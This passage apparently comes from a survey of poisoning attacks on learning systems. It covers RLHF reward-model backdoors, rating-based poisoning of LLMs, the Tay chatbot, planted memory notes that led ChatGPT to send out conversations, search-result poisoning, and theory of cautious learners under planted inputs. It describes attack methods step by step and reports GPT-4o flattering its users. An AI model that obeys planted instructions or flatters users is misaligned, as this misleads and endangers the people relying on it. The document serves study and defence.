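The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 210 of them, cut its accuracy at picking the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. It remained accurate on ordinary requests. The language model was much harder to corrupt. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor reliably survived both stages only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. Smaller shares were enough when the models trained for longer or the attack targeted a single topic.

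Rando and Tramèr attribute this resistance partly to the worker's limited access. The worker writes the requests but not the answers, and in the second stage the reward model scores the answers. If all workers do the same amount of work, 5% is the entire output of one worker in twenty. One dishonest worker among several hundred would fall far short of that, but a subcontractor who supplies a tenth of the workforce could exceed it.

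### Ratings from ordinary users

Users can rate a system's answers without a contract. *FDI* (2024), which studies programming assistants, describes itself as the first analysis of attacks through the feedback that such systems collect. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to false facts. Its attacker is an ordinary user who can type requests and vote answers up or down. The attacker can't write the model's answers, so they get the model to produce a false statement some of the time and vote for it whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on these votes, the resulting change affects every user.

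Most of the experiments used an open model with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which came from the attacker. One set of votes promoted a made-up African animal. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of two-option questions, and afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version only made the model unsure. For a false report about the stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, since 100 of them mixed with 10,000 honest ones still produced a rate of 73%.

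The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the same volume, the model went back to its earlier, correct answers about both the animal and the stock market. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, only 16% of the model's free-form answers contained the falsehood. Insecure code was an exception. After training, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its programs, probably because it had already seen that setting in real code and the votes only had to make it more common.

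The training method also made a large difference. Hillel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with direct preference optimization, a widely used method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The false description appeared in 11% of two-option answers and 5% of free ones. Both figures are far below the earlier 51% and 65%, although the researchers describe the effects as comparable.

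The channel an attacker can write to matters as much as the number of examples they submit. When the researchers inserted 200 poisoned examples directly into the training set, as a dishonest employee might, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of its free-form answers. The same number of poisoned ratings from a user had no such effect. A defender should therefore protect the files that store ratings more than the rating buttons, even though many more people can use the buttons. The researchers did not attack a commercial system, where the company may discard suspicious votes and one user would supply much less than 1% of the ratings.

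Ratings can change a commercial model even when nobody is attacking it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

### Tay and systems that learn from live use

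Anyone who can use a product can write to its live stream of cases just by sending a message. If the product also learns from that stream, users can change how it treats other people. Microsoft discovered this in March 2016, when it released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter. The company advertised that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it. Within hours, groups of users got it to post racist messages and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

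Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologized two days after Tay's launch. He said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness that the company had overlooked. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users, and a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, had already talked with about 40 million people in China without such trouble. Neither the tests nor the experience with XiaoIce had prepared the company for people who wanted the system to fail.

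Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. Many of its worst posts were repetition, because users could tell it to repeat whatever they typed. Others were replies to innocent questions, but Microsoft didn't explain how much of this behaviour Tay had learned from earlier conversations.

Today's chatbots mostly learn from users slowly. Since August 2025, Anthropic has asked users of its consumer products whether it may train on their chats, but a chat can affect a model only through a later training run. Cursor's coding products, Composer and Tab, learn from users much faster. Tab can change even more often than Composer. Cursor has said that it needs only an hour and a half to two hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next one.

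Frequent updates help an attacker who wants to experiment. With a new version every five hours, as with Composer, they can see the effect of one attempt and adjust the next up to four times a day. With a release every three months, they get four attempts a year and may not be able to tell which of their inputs had an effect. In the earlier terms, a fast cycle turns an oblivious adversary into an adaptive one. But it also lets the company replace a bad version within hours if somebody notices the problem. Tests before each release help too, but they can only catch behaviour that the testers thought to look for.

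### Notes that an assistant keeps

An adversary can also influence later answers without any training. Many assistants keep notes about a user, such as a preferred language or an employer's name, and add them to the model's input at the start of each new conversation. A planted note gets in as follows:

1. The user asks the assistant to read something from outside, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.
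2. The text includes an instruction to remember some claim or rule, and the assistant mistakes it for the user's own wish.
3. The assistant saves the note.
4. In later conversations, the software loads the planted note together with the genuine ones, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

The note stays in effect after the user closes the page, and it may affect conversations on unrelated subjects until somebody finds and deletes it. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac application send the user's later conversations to an outside server. OpenAI then closed that leak.

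By 2026, companies were using the same method for marketing. In February, Microsoft's security researchers reported on "Summarize with AI" buttons on commercial websites. The buttons opened an AI assistant with a prepared prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. They counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many assistants saved the instruction or changed their advice because of it.

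Anyone whose text an assistant reads can try to plant a note, and assistants now read text from many more places. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count more than 10,000 public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. They argue that defences designed for a model that only answers questions don't carry over to one that fetches data and takes actions. A planted note is more dangerous when the model can take actions, because it may act on the note before a person reviews the decision.

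### Poisoning for profit and in protest

Search results are another way to reach a model during use. Assistants often search the web before they answer, so a post can influence an answer the day it appears. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that peptide sellers were spamming a Reddit forum for biohackers (people who experiment on their own bodies) to influence what ChatGPT and Google tell users.

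Other people post falsehoods in protest against AI. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai invent stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. One of their favourites is that the US vice president, JD Vance, has died of rabies. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI-generated answers stated that Vance had died of rabies after infecting President Trump, who had also died. Dellinger blames both the campaign and the AI, which combined its sources poorly (*DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, 2026).

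The falsehood most likely reached DuckDuckGo through search results. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the forum started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Several of the models DuckDuckGo used, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, came out before the forum started, so they can't have learned the story from it in training. The campaign was also easier because hardly anyone else writes about Vance and rabies, so a search for the two together finds mainly the planted posts. The same number of posts would have had much more competition on a subject with thousands of honest pages.

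A project called Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, does target training. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how it asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers an endless supply of computer code with hidden errors. On the project's website, its members call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to damage it. One member told *The Register* that they work for major US AI companies. If that is true, some of them may know how their employers filter training data, which could give them an advantage over an ordinary protester.

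Supporters see such campaigns as civil disobedience. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) likens them to older workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. But people outside the campaigns also rely on these systems, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns of a large risk of collateral damage.

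A website owner is a stronger adversary than a commenter. The owner doesn't need a comment system and can fill a whole page with poison, while a commenter adds a few dozen words to somebody else's text. The page still has to pass the filters, but code with a subtle error may get through because it looks much like working code. Poison Fountain's goal, however, is to make models worse in general, which should take far more data than changing one answer, because correct examples of the same kind of code will outnumber the faulty ones. When Landymore wrote about it, nobody knew how many owners would join or how easily AI companies could remove the faulty code.

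## How an adversary exploits the rule for when to ask

An adversary can harm a cautious learner even when every answer is truthful. In the cut-off example, they only need to choose the order of the cases. Suppose the right cut-off is 500 and the adversary supplies the whole stream, sending case 1, then 999, then 2, then 998, and so on inwards. Each answer then rules out only one cut-off, so the learner has to ask about all 999 cases. In random order, it would have needed about 14 queries.

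Random order requires fewer questions because one answer usually settles many other cases, whereas an answer about one of the adversary's cases settles only that case. When a random safe case scores higher than every earlier safe one, its score is on average about halfway between the previous highest safe score and the boundary, so its label settles about half of the safe cases still in doubt.

To force all 999 queries, the adversary needs to know roughly where the boundary is, which is easy for anyone who can judge dangerous messages as well as the mentor can. An adversary with no idea where it is could still alternate between the two ends, working inward. If the right cut-off were 300, this would force 599 queries, because the 599th would be case 300, which the mentor would call dangerous, settling every case above it. If all cut-offs are equally likely, the average is about 500 queries.

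### When the mentor's time runs out

Suppose the mentor has time for only 100 answers. That would almost always be enough if the cases came in random order. In the hostile order, the learner uses all 100 on cases 1 to 50 and 950 to 999, which leaves 899 cases in doubt. It can then wait for the mentor and delay honest users' messages, block every doubtful case and lose those messages, or guess. If it guesses by majority and the right cut-off is 300, it lets through the 200 dangerous cases from 300 to 499, so an adversary who planned this would send those next.

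Sayedi and colleagues showed that a learner allowed one mistake needs only about 45 queries, whatever order the inputs arrive in. Allowing the mistake protects the mentor's time but lets the adversary influence which case the learner gets wrong.

Instead of exhausting the mentor, an adversary may want to steer the learner's questions towards cases that teach it little or teach it something harmful. They may also want to keep the learner ignorant of some region until a mistake there would do the most damage, for example by sending the filter nothing between 300 and 499 until the day of the attack. This ignorance hurts a learner that has run out of answers, or one that its designers built to ask less and less often. A learner that always asks when it is unsure will ask about the first case from that region, so ignorance alone doesn't hurt it.

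### The impossibility theorem

Designers want the rate of queries to fall towards zero so that the mentor can eventually leave. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any learner whose query rate falls to zero, there is some mentor's rule under which the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even though the mentor never would. The theorem doesn't require hostile inputs. It holds when the cases arrive at random, and even when the learner knows all of them in advance. It assumes the worst rule for the learner to discover, not the worst order of cases.

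The proof builds such a rule. In a numerical version, each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has two possible actions. This range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each one. The wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, because the proof has to respect the local generalization assumption. If the constant L in that assumption is 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average.

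If the learner faces a million random cases and can ask about only 100 of them, at least 9,900 sections remain unknown, because an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The learner picks the wrong action in about half of the unknown sections, and it gets no warning because it never observes how risky an action was. It makes nearly 500,000 wrong choices, and the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is less than 1 in 200,000.

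The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries, so that most sections stay unknown, and much smaller than the number of cases, so that the same unknown sections come up repeatedly. With a million sections for a million cases, each mistake would carry so little risk that even a learner that was always wrong would escape catastrophe about 78% of the time. A suitable number always exists in the long run if queries make up a share of cases that shrinks toward zero.

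### Assumptions that restore safety

The construction needs a more complicated rule as the number of cases grows, so a designer can block it by limiting the class of rules in advance. The main guarantees of Plaut and colleagues require such a limit, either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension. These guarantees don't cover cut-offs on a continuous scale when an adversary picks every case.

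For that situation, Plaut and colleagues give a separate method. The learner divides the scale into short intervals, asks once in each interval where a case arrives, and reuses the answer for later cases there. When an interval has received a set number of cases, the learner splits it in two and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. An adversary can keep sending cases near the boundary, but the learner's errors there move closer to it and become less risky. For a million cases on a scale from 0 to 1, with L equal to 1, one setting guarantees at most 50,000 queries and a 4% extra chance of catastrophe. For a billion cases, the limits can be 5 million queries and 0.4%.

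These limits hold for any cases the adversary chooses, but only if errors near the boundary do little harm. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, a learner that asks ever more rarely again cannot be safe, even with random cases and a very simple class of rules. In their example, the mentor treats one narrow interval differently from the rest of the scale, and a single mistake is fatal. The learner will probably never ask about a case in that interval, but such a case will eventually arrive.

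A defender therefore needs to know how much harm a slightly wrong action can do. A car that brakes a metre late is often nearly as safe as one that brakes on time, but two computer commands that differ by one character can have completely different effects. The paper also leaves open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against fully hostile inputs. The later guarantee by Plaut and colleagues for irreversible actions assumes that a fixed transition rule, rather than an adversary, produces each new situation.

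### Planting examples where the learner will look

Letting a learner choose its own questions gives an adversary another way to attack it. In active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled examples and picks which ones the mentor should label, because labels are expensive. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example nearest the learner's current boundary between categories. Anyone who can add examples to the pool can therefore influence what the learner picks by placing some at that boundary.

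An attack published in 2014 did this, but Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that its assumptions were unrealistic. In that attack, the adversary knew the true distribution of the data, and the mentor apparently mislabelled some of the planted examples. Their own experiments showed that the attack can work with truthful labels. Their learner started with ten labelled examples and a pool of 190, and the adversary added one example before each query. The adversary created each addition by moving existing examples onto the learner's current boundary and choosing the one that would help the learner least.

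On simple data with two numbers per example, the attack raised the error rate for about the first 15 queries, and then the learner recovered. Once its boundary was nearly right, planted examples on that boundary could help refine it. The delay was much longer when the learner had to tell handwritten fives from sixes in images of 784 pixels. Some of the planted images looked like a five and a six on top of each other. A program labelled them in the experiment, but a human mentor could have rejected them as unreadable.

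Miller and colleagues tested a defense that mixes two selection rules at random. With probability p, the learner picks the example expected to improve it most, and otherwise it picks the one it is least sure about. Under attack, the learner did better as p rose from 25% to 75%. Without an attack, all these mixtures performed about equally well, so the protection had almost no downside. Choosing every example at random also resisted the attack, but performed worse without one. The adversary in these tests planted examples only for the uncertainty rule, and one who knew about the mixture might have done more damage.

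### Making different pictures look identical

Active learning is more vulnerable when it relies on a public model. Developers with few labelled images often use transfer learning, in which a large network trained by somebody else turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and the developer trains only a small network on those features. Müller and Böttinger (2021), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, attacked a system that combines active learning with transfer learning. Their adversary knows the public network, but not the small network or the rule for choosing queries, and cannot change any label.

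The adversary takes ordinary pictures of animals such as birds, horses and dogs, and adds faint noise to each until the public network gives it features that are all zero. Such features are rare in real pictures, so the learner is unsure about the planted ones from the start. A person still sees a bird or a horse and labels it correctly, so the learner receives contradictory labels for identical features. It therefore remains unsure about every picture of this kind and keeps asking for more labels.

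In each test, the learner began with 20 clean examples and made 500 queries from a pool that contained 500 planted examples. The table shows the results for two sets of images and one of spoken commands, each with ten categories.

| Data | Layers in the small network | Planted share of the pool | Queries spent on planted examples | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
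| STL10 images | 1 | 12.6% | 100% | 86.2% | 34.7% |
| STL10 images | 2 | 12.6% | 86% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 1 | 1.3% | 100% | 43.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2 | 1.3% | 83.2% | 42.8% | 34.1% |
| Spoken commands | 1 | 1.6% | 100% | 25.2% | 14.3% |
| Spoken commands | 2 | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

On average, the planted examples took 94.8% of the queries, so the attack wastes the mentor's time as well as damaging the learner. It also takes little computation. An ordinary laptop processor needed one to two minutes per example, or less than 16 hours for all 500. The damage to accuracy varied much more than the share of queries. The STL10 learner with a second layer used only 70 queries on clean images but still reached 70% accuracy. The learners for CIFAR-10 and spoken commands were weak even without an attack.

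Müller and Böttinger found that retraining the public network together with the small one completely removed the effect. But this takes much more computing and many labelled examples, which the developer doesn't have at the start. With so few examples, the retrained network may also fit them too closely and do badly on new ones. Picking some queries at random might help sooner. If the learner on STL10 picked three-quarters of its queries this way, about 330 of the 500 would go to clean images. Müller and Böttinger didn't test this or a check for large groups of different-looking pictures with identical features.

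### Using the learner's questions to plant a backdoor

An adversary can also use the selection rule to get a backdoor into the training data. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, studied an image classifier that is already in use and has to adapt to unfamiliar images. The adversary can see the classifier's parameters and alter some of the incoming images, but the mentor labels everything correctly. The attack has four steps:

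1. The adversary finds images of the target category that the classifier is unsure about.
2. They make many slightly different versions of each image, for example by blurring it or changing its brightness, and add a faint trigger to every version.
3. They keep the version that makes the classifier least sure, remove the trigger and repeat the process from there.
4. They put the best version, with its trigger, into the pool.

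The adversary plants images containing a trigger in the pool. The classifier requests labels for these images and learns to associate the trigger with the target category. It may then give the same label to an image of something else that contains the trigger. When planted images made up 0.5% to 1% of the pool, the attack succeeded up to 94% of the time, a 43% improvement over the same attack on a learner that picks examples at random.

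The selection rule makes the attack stronger by raising the share of poisoned images in the labelled data. In these experiments, the learner requested labels for 10% of the pool. If the adversary plants 1% of the pool and the learner selects every planted image, those images make up 10% of the newly labelled data, compared with about 1% under random selection. A defender who measures the share of poisoned images in the pool could therefore underestimate their share in the training data by a factor of ten. The adversary needs detailed access to the classifier, which is realistic for an openly published model but much less so for a private one.

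### Choosing queries the adversary can't predict

All these attacks depend on the adversary predicting what the learner will ask. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) analyse the extreme case, in which the adversary knows exactly which queries the learner will make. This adversary can also falsify labels. If they can corrupt a share η of a pool of m examples, they can make the learner's first ηm queries all fall on corrupted ones. With 1% of a pool of 10,000 corrupted, for instance, the learner might not see an uncorrupted example in its first 100 queries.

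One of their two repairs is to keep every hypothesis that contradicts at most ηm of the answers so far, instead of discarding a hypothesis after a single contradiction. The learner asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, and at the end it predicts only where they all agree. The right hypothesis always survives because the adversary can't produce more than ηm false contradictions.

In the cut-off example, suppose the adversary can corrupt 10 of the 999 cases. Any cut-off that remains at the end differs from the right one on at most 20 of the original cases. If the right cut-off is 500, the learner may have to abstain on cases 480 to 519, but it classifies the other 959 correctly whatever the adversary does. This protection requires more queries. Their number grows roughly in proportion to ηm plus the VC dimension, so the method saves many labels only when η is small. The designer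 must also choose η in advance, and the guarantee fails if the adversary corrupts more than that.

The other repair is to draw examples from the pool at random and then decide which of them to ask about, using a method that tolerates some wrong labels. An adversary who must corrupt the pool beforehand can't know which examples the learner will draw. The number of queries then no longer depends on the size of the pool, but the guarantee holds only with high probability, and the learner may have to abstain on more cases. This gives a theoretical basis for the random mixing that Miller and colleagues tested. However, the repair requires a pool. A filter that must handle each message as it arrives can randomize whether it asks, but it can't choose to see a more useful message first.

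### Sending a case to the wrong expert

Some systems have several mentors and must decide which one to ask. In learning to defer, a program called the rejector sends each case either to the main model or to one of several experts, who may be people or other models. An adversary may be able to change who receives a case by slightly altering the input. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* that, besides causing errors, the adversary may want to overload an expert or send more cases to a partner among the experts who earns a fee for each one.

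The main test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and three simulated experts. Each expert was reliable on certain categories, and the weakest covered only a few. The system classified 72.8% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 17.2% when the adversary altered the images to cause any wrong assignment, and to 13.4% when the adversary directed them to the weakest expert. Directing them to one or the other of the two stronger experts reduced accuracy less, to 54.4% and 45.4%. These figures are based on the assumption that the alteration affects only the rejector and that the experts answer as they would for the original image. That is plausible for a person who doesn't notice the change, but the alteration might also mislead an expert that is itself a program.

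The repair, called SARD, trains the rejector with an extra penalty if a small change to the input changes its scores for the experts. Accuracy rose from 17.2% to 49.8% under the general attack, and from 13.4% to 64.8% under the attack that used the weak expert, but fell from 72.8% to 67.0% on unaltered images. On these figures, the repair improves overall accuracy only if an adversary alters more than about 15% of the images, or about 10% if the adversary sends all the altered images to the weak expert. If the adversary picks the cases where errors do the most harm, the repair is worth using even when fewer images are altered.

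The repair reduced performance on unaltered inputs much less in two other tests by Montreuil and colleagues. For predicting house prices, the repaired system was as accurate as the original on unaltered inputs, and the attacks barely affected it. For finding objects in photographs, the repair lowered the score on unaltered images only from 44.4 to 43.9, but raised the score under the general attack from 9.7 to 39.0. With these scores, the repair improves the average once an adversary alters about 2% of the photographs.

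## Calculating the price of caution when some inputs are planted

In the cut-off example, the adversary could supply the whole stream. But most systems also serve ordinary users, whose cases arrive in an order the adversary doesn't control. Goel and colleagues built their injection model for these mixed streams. A designer can use it to calculate how many mistakes and needless abstentions an adversary can cause, however many cases they plant.

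### One round of the model

Before the first round, the adversary picks the right rule from the hypothesis class and the ordinary distribution, meaning how often each kind of case comes up in ordinary use. Neither changes afterwards. Each round then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to plant a case, without seeing the ordinary case that would otherwise arrive.
2. If they plant one, they may choose any case at all. If not, chance draws one from the ordinary distribution.
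3. The learner sees the case, but not where it came from, and either predicts a label or abstains.
4. The learner sees the true label, even if it abstained.

The learner is penalized for every wrong prediction and for every abstention on an ordinary case. Abstaining on a planted case carries no penalty, so the adversary can't raise the total simply by planting more cases.

Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner never finds out its total penalty. It can count its mistakes, but it isn't told which abstentions were wrongful. An operator who reads the logs has the same problem, because a thousand abstentions could mean a thousand blocked attacks or a thousand users who got no answer.

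### Where plain caution is enough

A learner that abstains whenever the remaining cut-offs disagree makes no mistakes and few wrongful abstentions. Among the first i ordinary cases, at most two would be in doubt if the learner knew the labels of all the others: the highest-scoring safe case and the lowest-scoring dangerous one. Since ordinary cases arrive in random order, the latest is one of those two with probability at most 2/i. Over a million rounds, these probabilities add up to about 28 wrongful abstentions. Planted cases can't raise that figure, because each true label can only settle more cases.

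Plain caution fails for a slightly richer class, such as filters that block every score between a lower and an upper limit. Even if all the cases so far have been safe, the filter could block a narrow band around the next score. A learner that abstains whenever it has any doubt would therefore abstain on every new score and be penalized for nearly all of its ordinary cases.

A bolder rule predicts a label when the nearest earlier cases on both sides of a new score share that label, and otherwise abstains. It makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals where the band is. Its wrongful abstentions grow only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Allowing one mistake can therefore prevent an enormous number of abstentions, much as it did for the learners of Sayedi and colleagues, who had no ordinary stream to rely on.

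### When the learner knows what ordinary cases look like

Goel and colleagues extended this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension, on condition that the learner knows the ordinary distribution. Blanchard and colleagues have since improved the result. For any positive number b that the designer chooses, their learner keeps within these limits over T rounds:

- mistakes: at most d × log(1 + b) / log(4/3)
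- expected wrongful abstentions: at most 2T/b

The table gives the limits for d = 1 and a million rounds.

| b | Most mistakes | Most expected wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 72 | 0.002 |

Making b a thousand times larger raises the limit on mistakes by 24 and cuts the limit on wrongful abstentions by 99.9%. The limit on mistakes grows in proportion to d, so for d = 10 and b = 1,000,000 it is 480, while the limit on wrongful abstentions stays at 2. For the same d and T, the limits in the 2023 result were about 1,400 mistakes and 60 wrongful abstentions.

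The learner tracks a number called the potential, which measures how much it still has to learn. For d = 1, the potential is 1 + b × s, where s is the share of ordinary cases on which the remaining rules disagree. The learner needs the ordinary distribution to calculate s. When a case arrives, the learner calculates what the potential would become under each of the two possible labels. If both results are more than three-quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher result.

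Suppose ordinary scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the right cut-off is somewhere between 40 and 60. Then 20% of ordinary cases are in dispute, and with b = 1,000,000 the potential is 200,001. A message arrives with a score of 45. If it is dangerous, the cut-off must be between 40 and 45, and the potential falls to 50,001. If it is safe, the cut-off is between 45 and 60, and the potential falls only to 150,001. The learner predicts "safe". If that prediction is wrong, the disputed share drops from 20% to 5%.

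Every mistake therefore cuts the potential by at least a quarter. The potential starts at no more than 1 + b and never falls below 1. A potential of one million, for example, can lose a quarter of its value only 48 times without falling below 1. None of this depends on assumptions about the stream, so the limit on mistakes holds whatever inputs the adversary plants.

For d = 1, this learner abstains only if s is below 1/b, which here means that fewer than one ordinary case in a million is in dispute. It therefore guesses early, while a mistake still teaches it a lot, and abstains late, when ordinary cases hardly ever fall in the disputed region. A learner that guessed by majority would never stop guessing, so on a continuous scale an adversary could keep it making mistakes for ever.

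For larger d, the potential has an extra term for each k from 2 to d. Each term is bᵏ times the probability that the remaining rules could label k random ordinary cases in every possible way. The starting value is at most (1 + b)ᵈ, which is why the limit on mistakes contains the factor d.

### When it doesn't know

A learner that doesn't know the ordinary distribution could try to estimate s from the cases it has seen, but an adversary can easily spoil this estimate. Planting thousands of copies of a settled case makes disputed cases look rare in the record, even though ordinary users send them as often as before.

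Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by counting cases instead of estimating a share, since planted copies can't dilute a count. For d = 1, the new potential is 1 + w × n, where n is the number of past cases whose labels the learner couldn't have worked out from all the others, and w is a small weight such as 1/1,000. The learner then applies the same three-quarters rule as before.

Each new case raises this potential by a factor of at most 1 + w, and each mistake still cuts it by at least a quarter. The potential starts at 1 and can't go below 1, so it must grow before the learner can make a mistake. With w = 1/1,000, each mistake cancels about 288 rounds of growth, which limits the learner to about 3,500 mistakes in a million rounds.

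The proof also uses random order to bound wrongful abstentions. Any record of true labels contains at most about 2,000 cases on which the learner would have abstained had that case arrived last. The learner therefore abstains on the i-th ordinary case with probability at most 2,000/i. Over a million rounds, these bounds add up to about 14,500 wrongful abstentions.

A refined version, which gives older cases more weight, removes a logarithmic factor from this second figure. For any a from 0 up to but not including 1, it makes mistakes of order Tᵃ and wrongful abstentions of order d × T¹⁻ᵃ. Here are the figures for d = 1 and a million rounds, with the constants dropped:

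| a | Mistakes | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 32 | 32,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 32 |

The constants are not small. The simpler version's limits for the same setting as the middle row are 3,500 and 14,500, so the table is useful for comparing settings but not for predicting the actual number of errors. For larger d, the balanced setting gives about √(dT) errors of each kind, which is 10,000 for d = 100.

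A designer can choose the value of a by deciding how much worse a mistake is than a wrongful abstention. If a mistake is 100 times as bad, the setting with the least total harm gives about 100 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions. If it is 10,000 times as bad, that setting gives about 10 mistakes and 100,000 abstentions, and the system may be turning away one user in ten.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. Its balanced setting allowed errors of order T to the power 3/4, or about 32,000 mistakes in the same million rounds. Before that, Goel and colleagues had algorithms only for rectangles and for classes with d = 1, and Heinzler found a fault in the d = 1 algorithm. The original version could repeat the same kind of mistake on simple cut-offs without reducing the quantity that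 was supposed to limit its mistakes. The corrected version predicts only one of the two labels when it is in doubt.

The trade-off between mistakes and abstentions affects only classes in which many past cases can be in doubt at once. With cut-offs, n is never more than 2, so the potential stays close to 1 and the learner abstains on every disputed case. It then behaves exactly like the plain cautious learner.

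### Why no learner can avoid the trade-off

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) presents such a class, with a VC dimension of only 1. The class can be illustrated with a computer on which every folder contains 1,000 subfolders. The right rule marks the folders along a single path down from the top as sensitive and all others as harmless. No two folders can have all four combinations of labels. If one is inside the other, the inner one can't be sensitive while the outer one is harmless. If neither contains the other, they can't both be sensitive.

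For a stream of a million cases, the adversary prepares 1,000 blocks of 1,000 cases. The first block consists of random subfolders of the top folder, exactly one of which is sensitive. The second consists of random subfolders of that sensitive one, and so on down the path. One block, picked at random, contains the ordinary cases, and the adversary plants all the others. The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which one is ordinary.

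When a subfolder comes up for the first time and the sensitive one in this block hasn't appeared yet, the learner has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong if it predicts. If it abstains, there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is the ordinary block, in which case the abstention counts as wrongful. Its expected loss is at least a thousandth of an error either way, and what it learns in one block doesn't help it in the next. After allowing for repeated subfolders, the proof gives an expected total of at least 199 mistakes and wrongful abstentions in a million rounds.

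The same stream would be easy for a learner given the ordinary distribution. It could identify the 1,000 subfolders that ordinary users open and abstain on everything else without penalty. Among those 1,000, it could call every subfolder harmless until the sensitive one appeared, making at most one mistake. The general formula gives a looser limit of 50 on its total.

The adversary in this argument fixes its whole plan in advance, so it can do this damage without watching the learner. Yu and Blanchard extended the lower bound to unequal trade-offs. For any a, some adversary of this kind causes either Tᵃ/32 expected mistakes or T¹⁻ᵃ/2 expected wrongful abstentions. Over a million rounds, a learner that always keeps its expected mistakes below 48 therefore makes at least 325 expected wrongful abstentions against some adversary, compared with 2 for a learner that knows the ordinary distribution.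 Blanchard and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for every d, so for classes in general, only the constants in their trade-off could still improve.

### What a trusted sample is worth

Goel and colleagues assume that the learner can calculate any property of the ordinary distribution without error, but few defenders know that distribution exactly. According to Edelman and Goel, estimating those properties in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows as T to a power proportional to d. A defender is more likely to have a limited collection of trusted cases, such as messages from customers whose identity the company has checked. Edelman and Goel leave open how many of these would be enough.

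Yu and Blanchard give a partial answer as a step in their proof. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about d²/ε trusted cases are enough to keep the rate of wrongful abstentions to order ε against an adversary who plans in advance. For d = 1, ε = 1/1,000 and a million rounds, their theorem guarantees fewer than 35 mistakes and at most 18,000 wrongful abstentions. But with its actual constants, it requires about 330 million trusted cases, or 330 for every round. A far smaller sample may work in practice, because people seldom optimize the constants in proofs like this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

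Heinzler mentions another way to get such a sample. If somebody told the learner after each abstention whether the case had been planted, it could abstain until it had collected n ordinary cases, then estimate the distribution from those. It would make n wrongful abstentions in the process. An operator could supply this information by investigating where the abstained cases came from. The investigation has to be reliable, because any planted case that passes as ordinary would distort the estimate.

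### Adversaries who react and answers that stay hidden

If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, its limits also hold against an adaptive adversary, who watches every decision before choosing the next case. They hold whether or not the learner sees the right answer after abstaining, because it updates its set of rules only after a mistake.

Without that knowledge, the guarantee for every class covers only oblivious adversaries, who choose all their planted cases beforehand. The proof relies on reordering the ordinary cases while keeping the planted ones the same. An adaptive adversary would respond to the new order with different planted cases, so the proof doesn't apply. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether every class with a finite VC dimension can be learned against such an adversary.

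A guarantee does exist for classes with some additional structure, such as linear classifiers, which divide the cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. But the limits contain the fifth power of log T, where T is the number of rounds, and that is about 500,000 for a million rounds. With two features per case and a = 1/2, the stream would need roughly 10²⁰ cases before the limit on wrongful abstentions fell below the number of cases.

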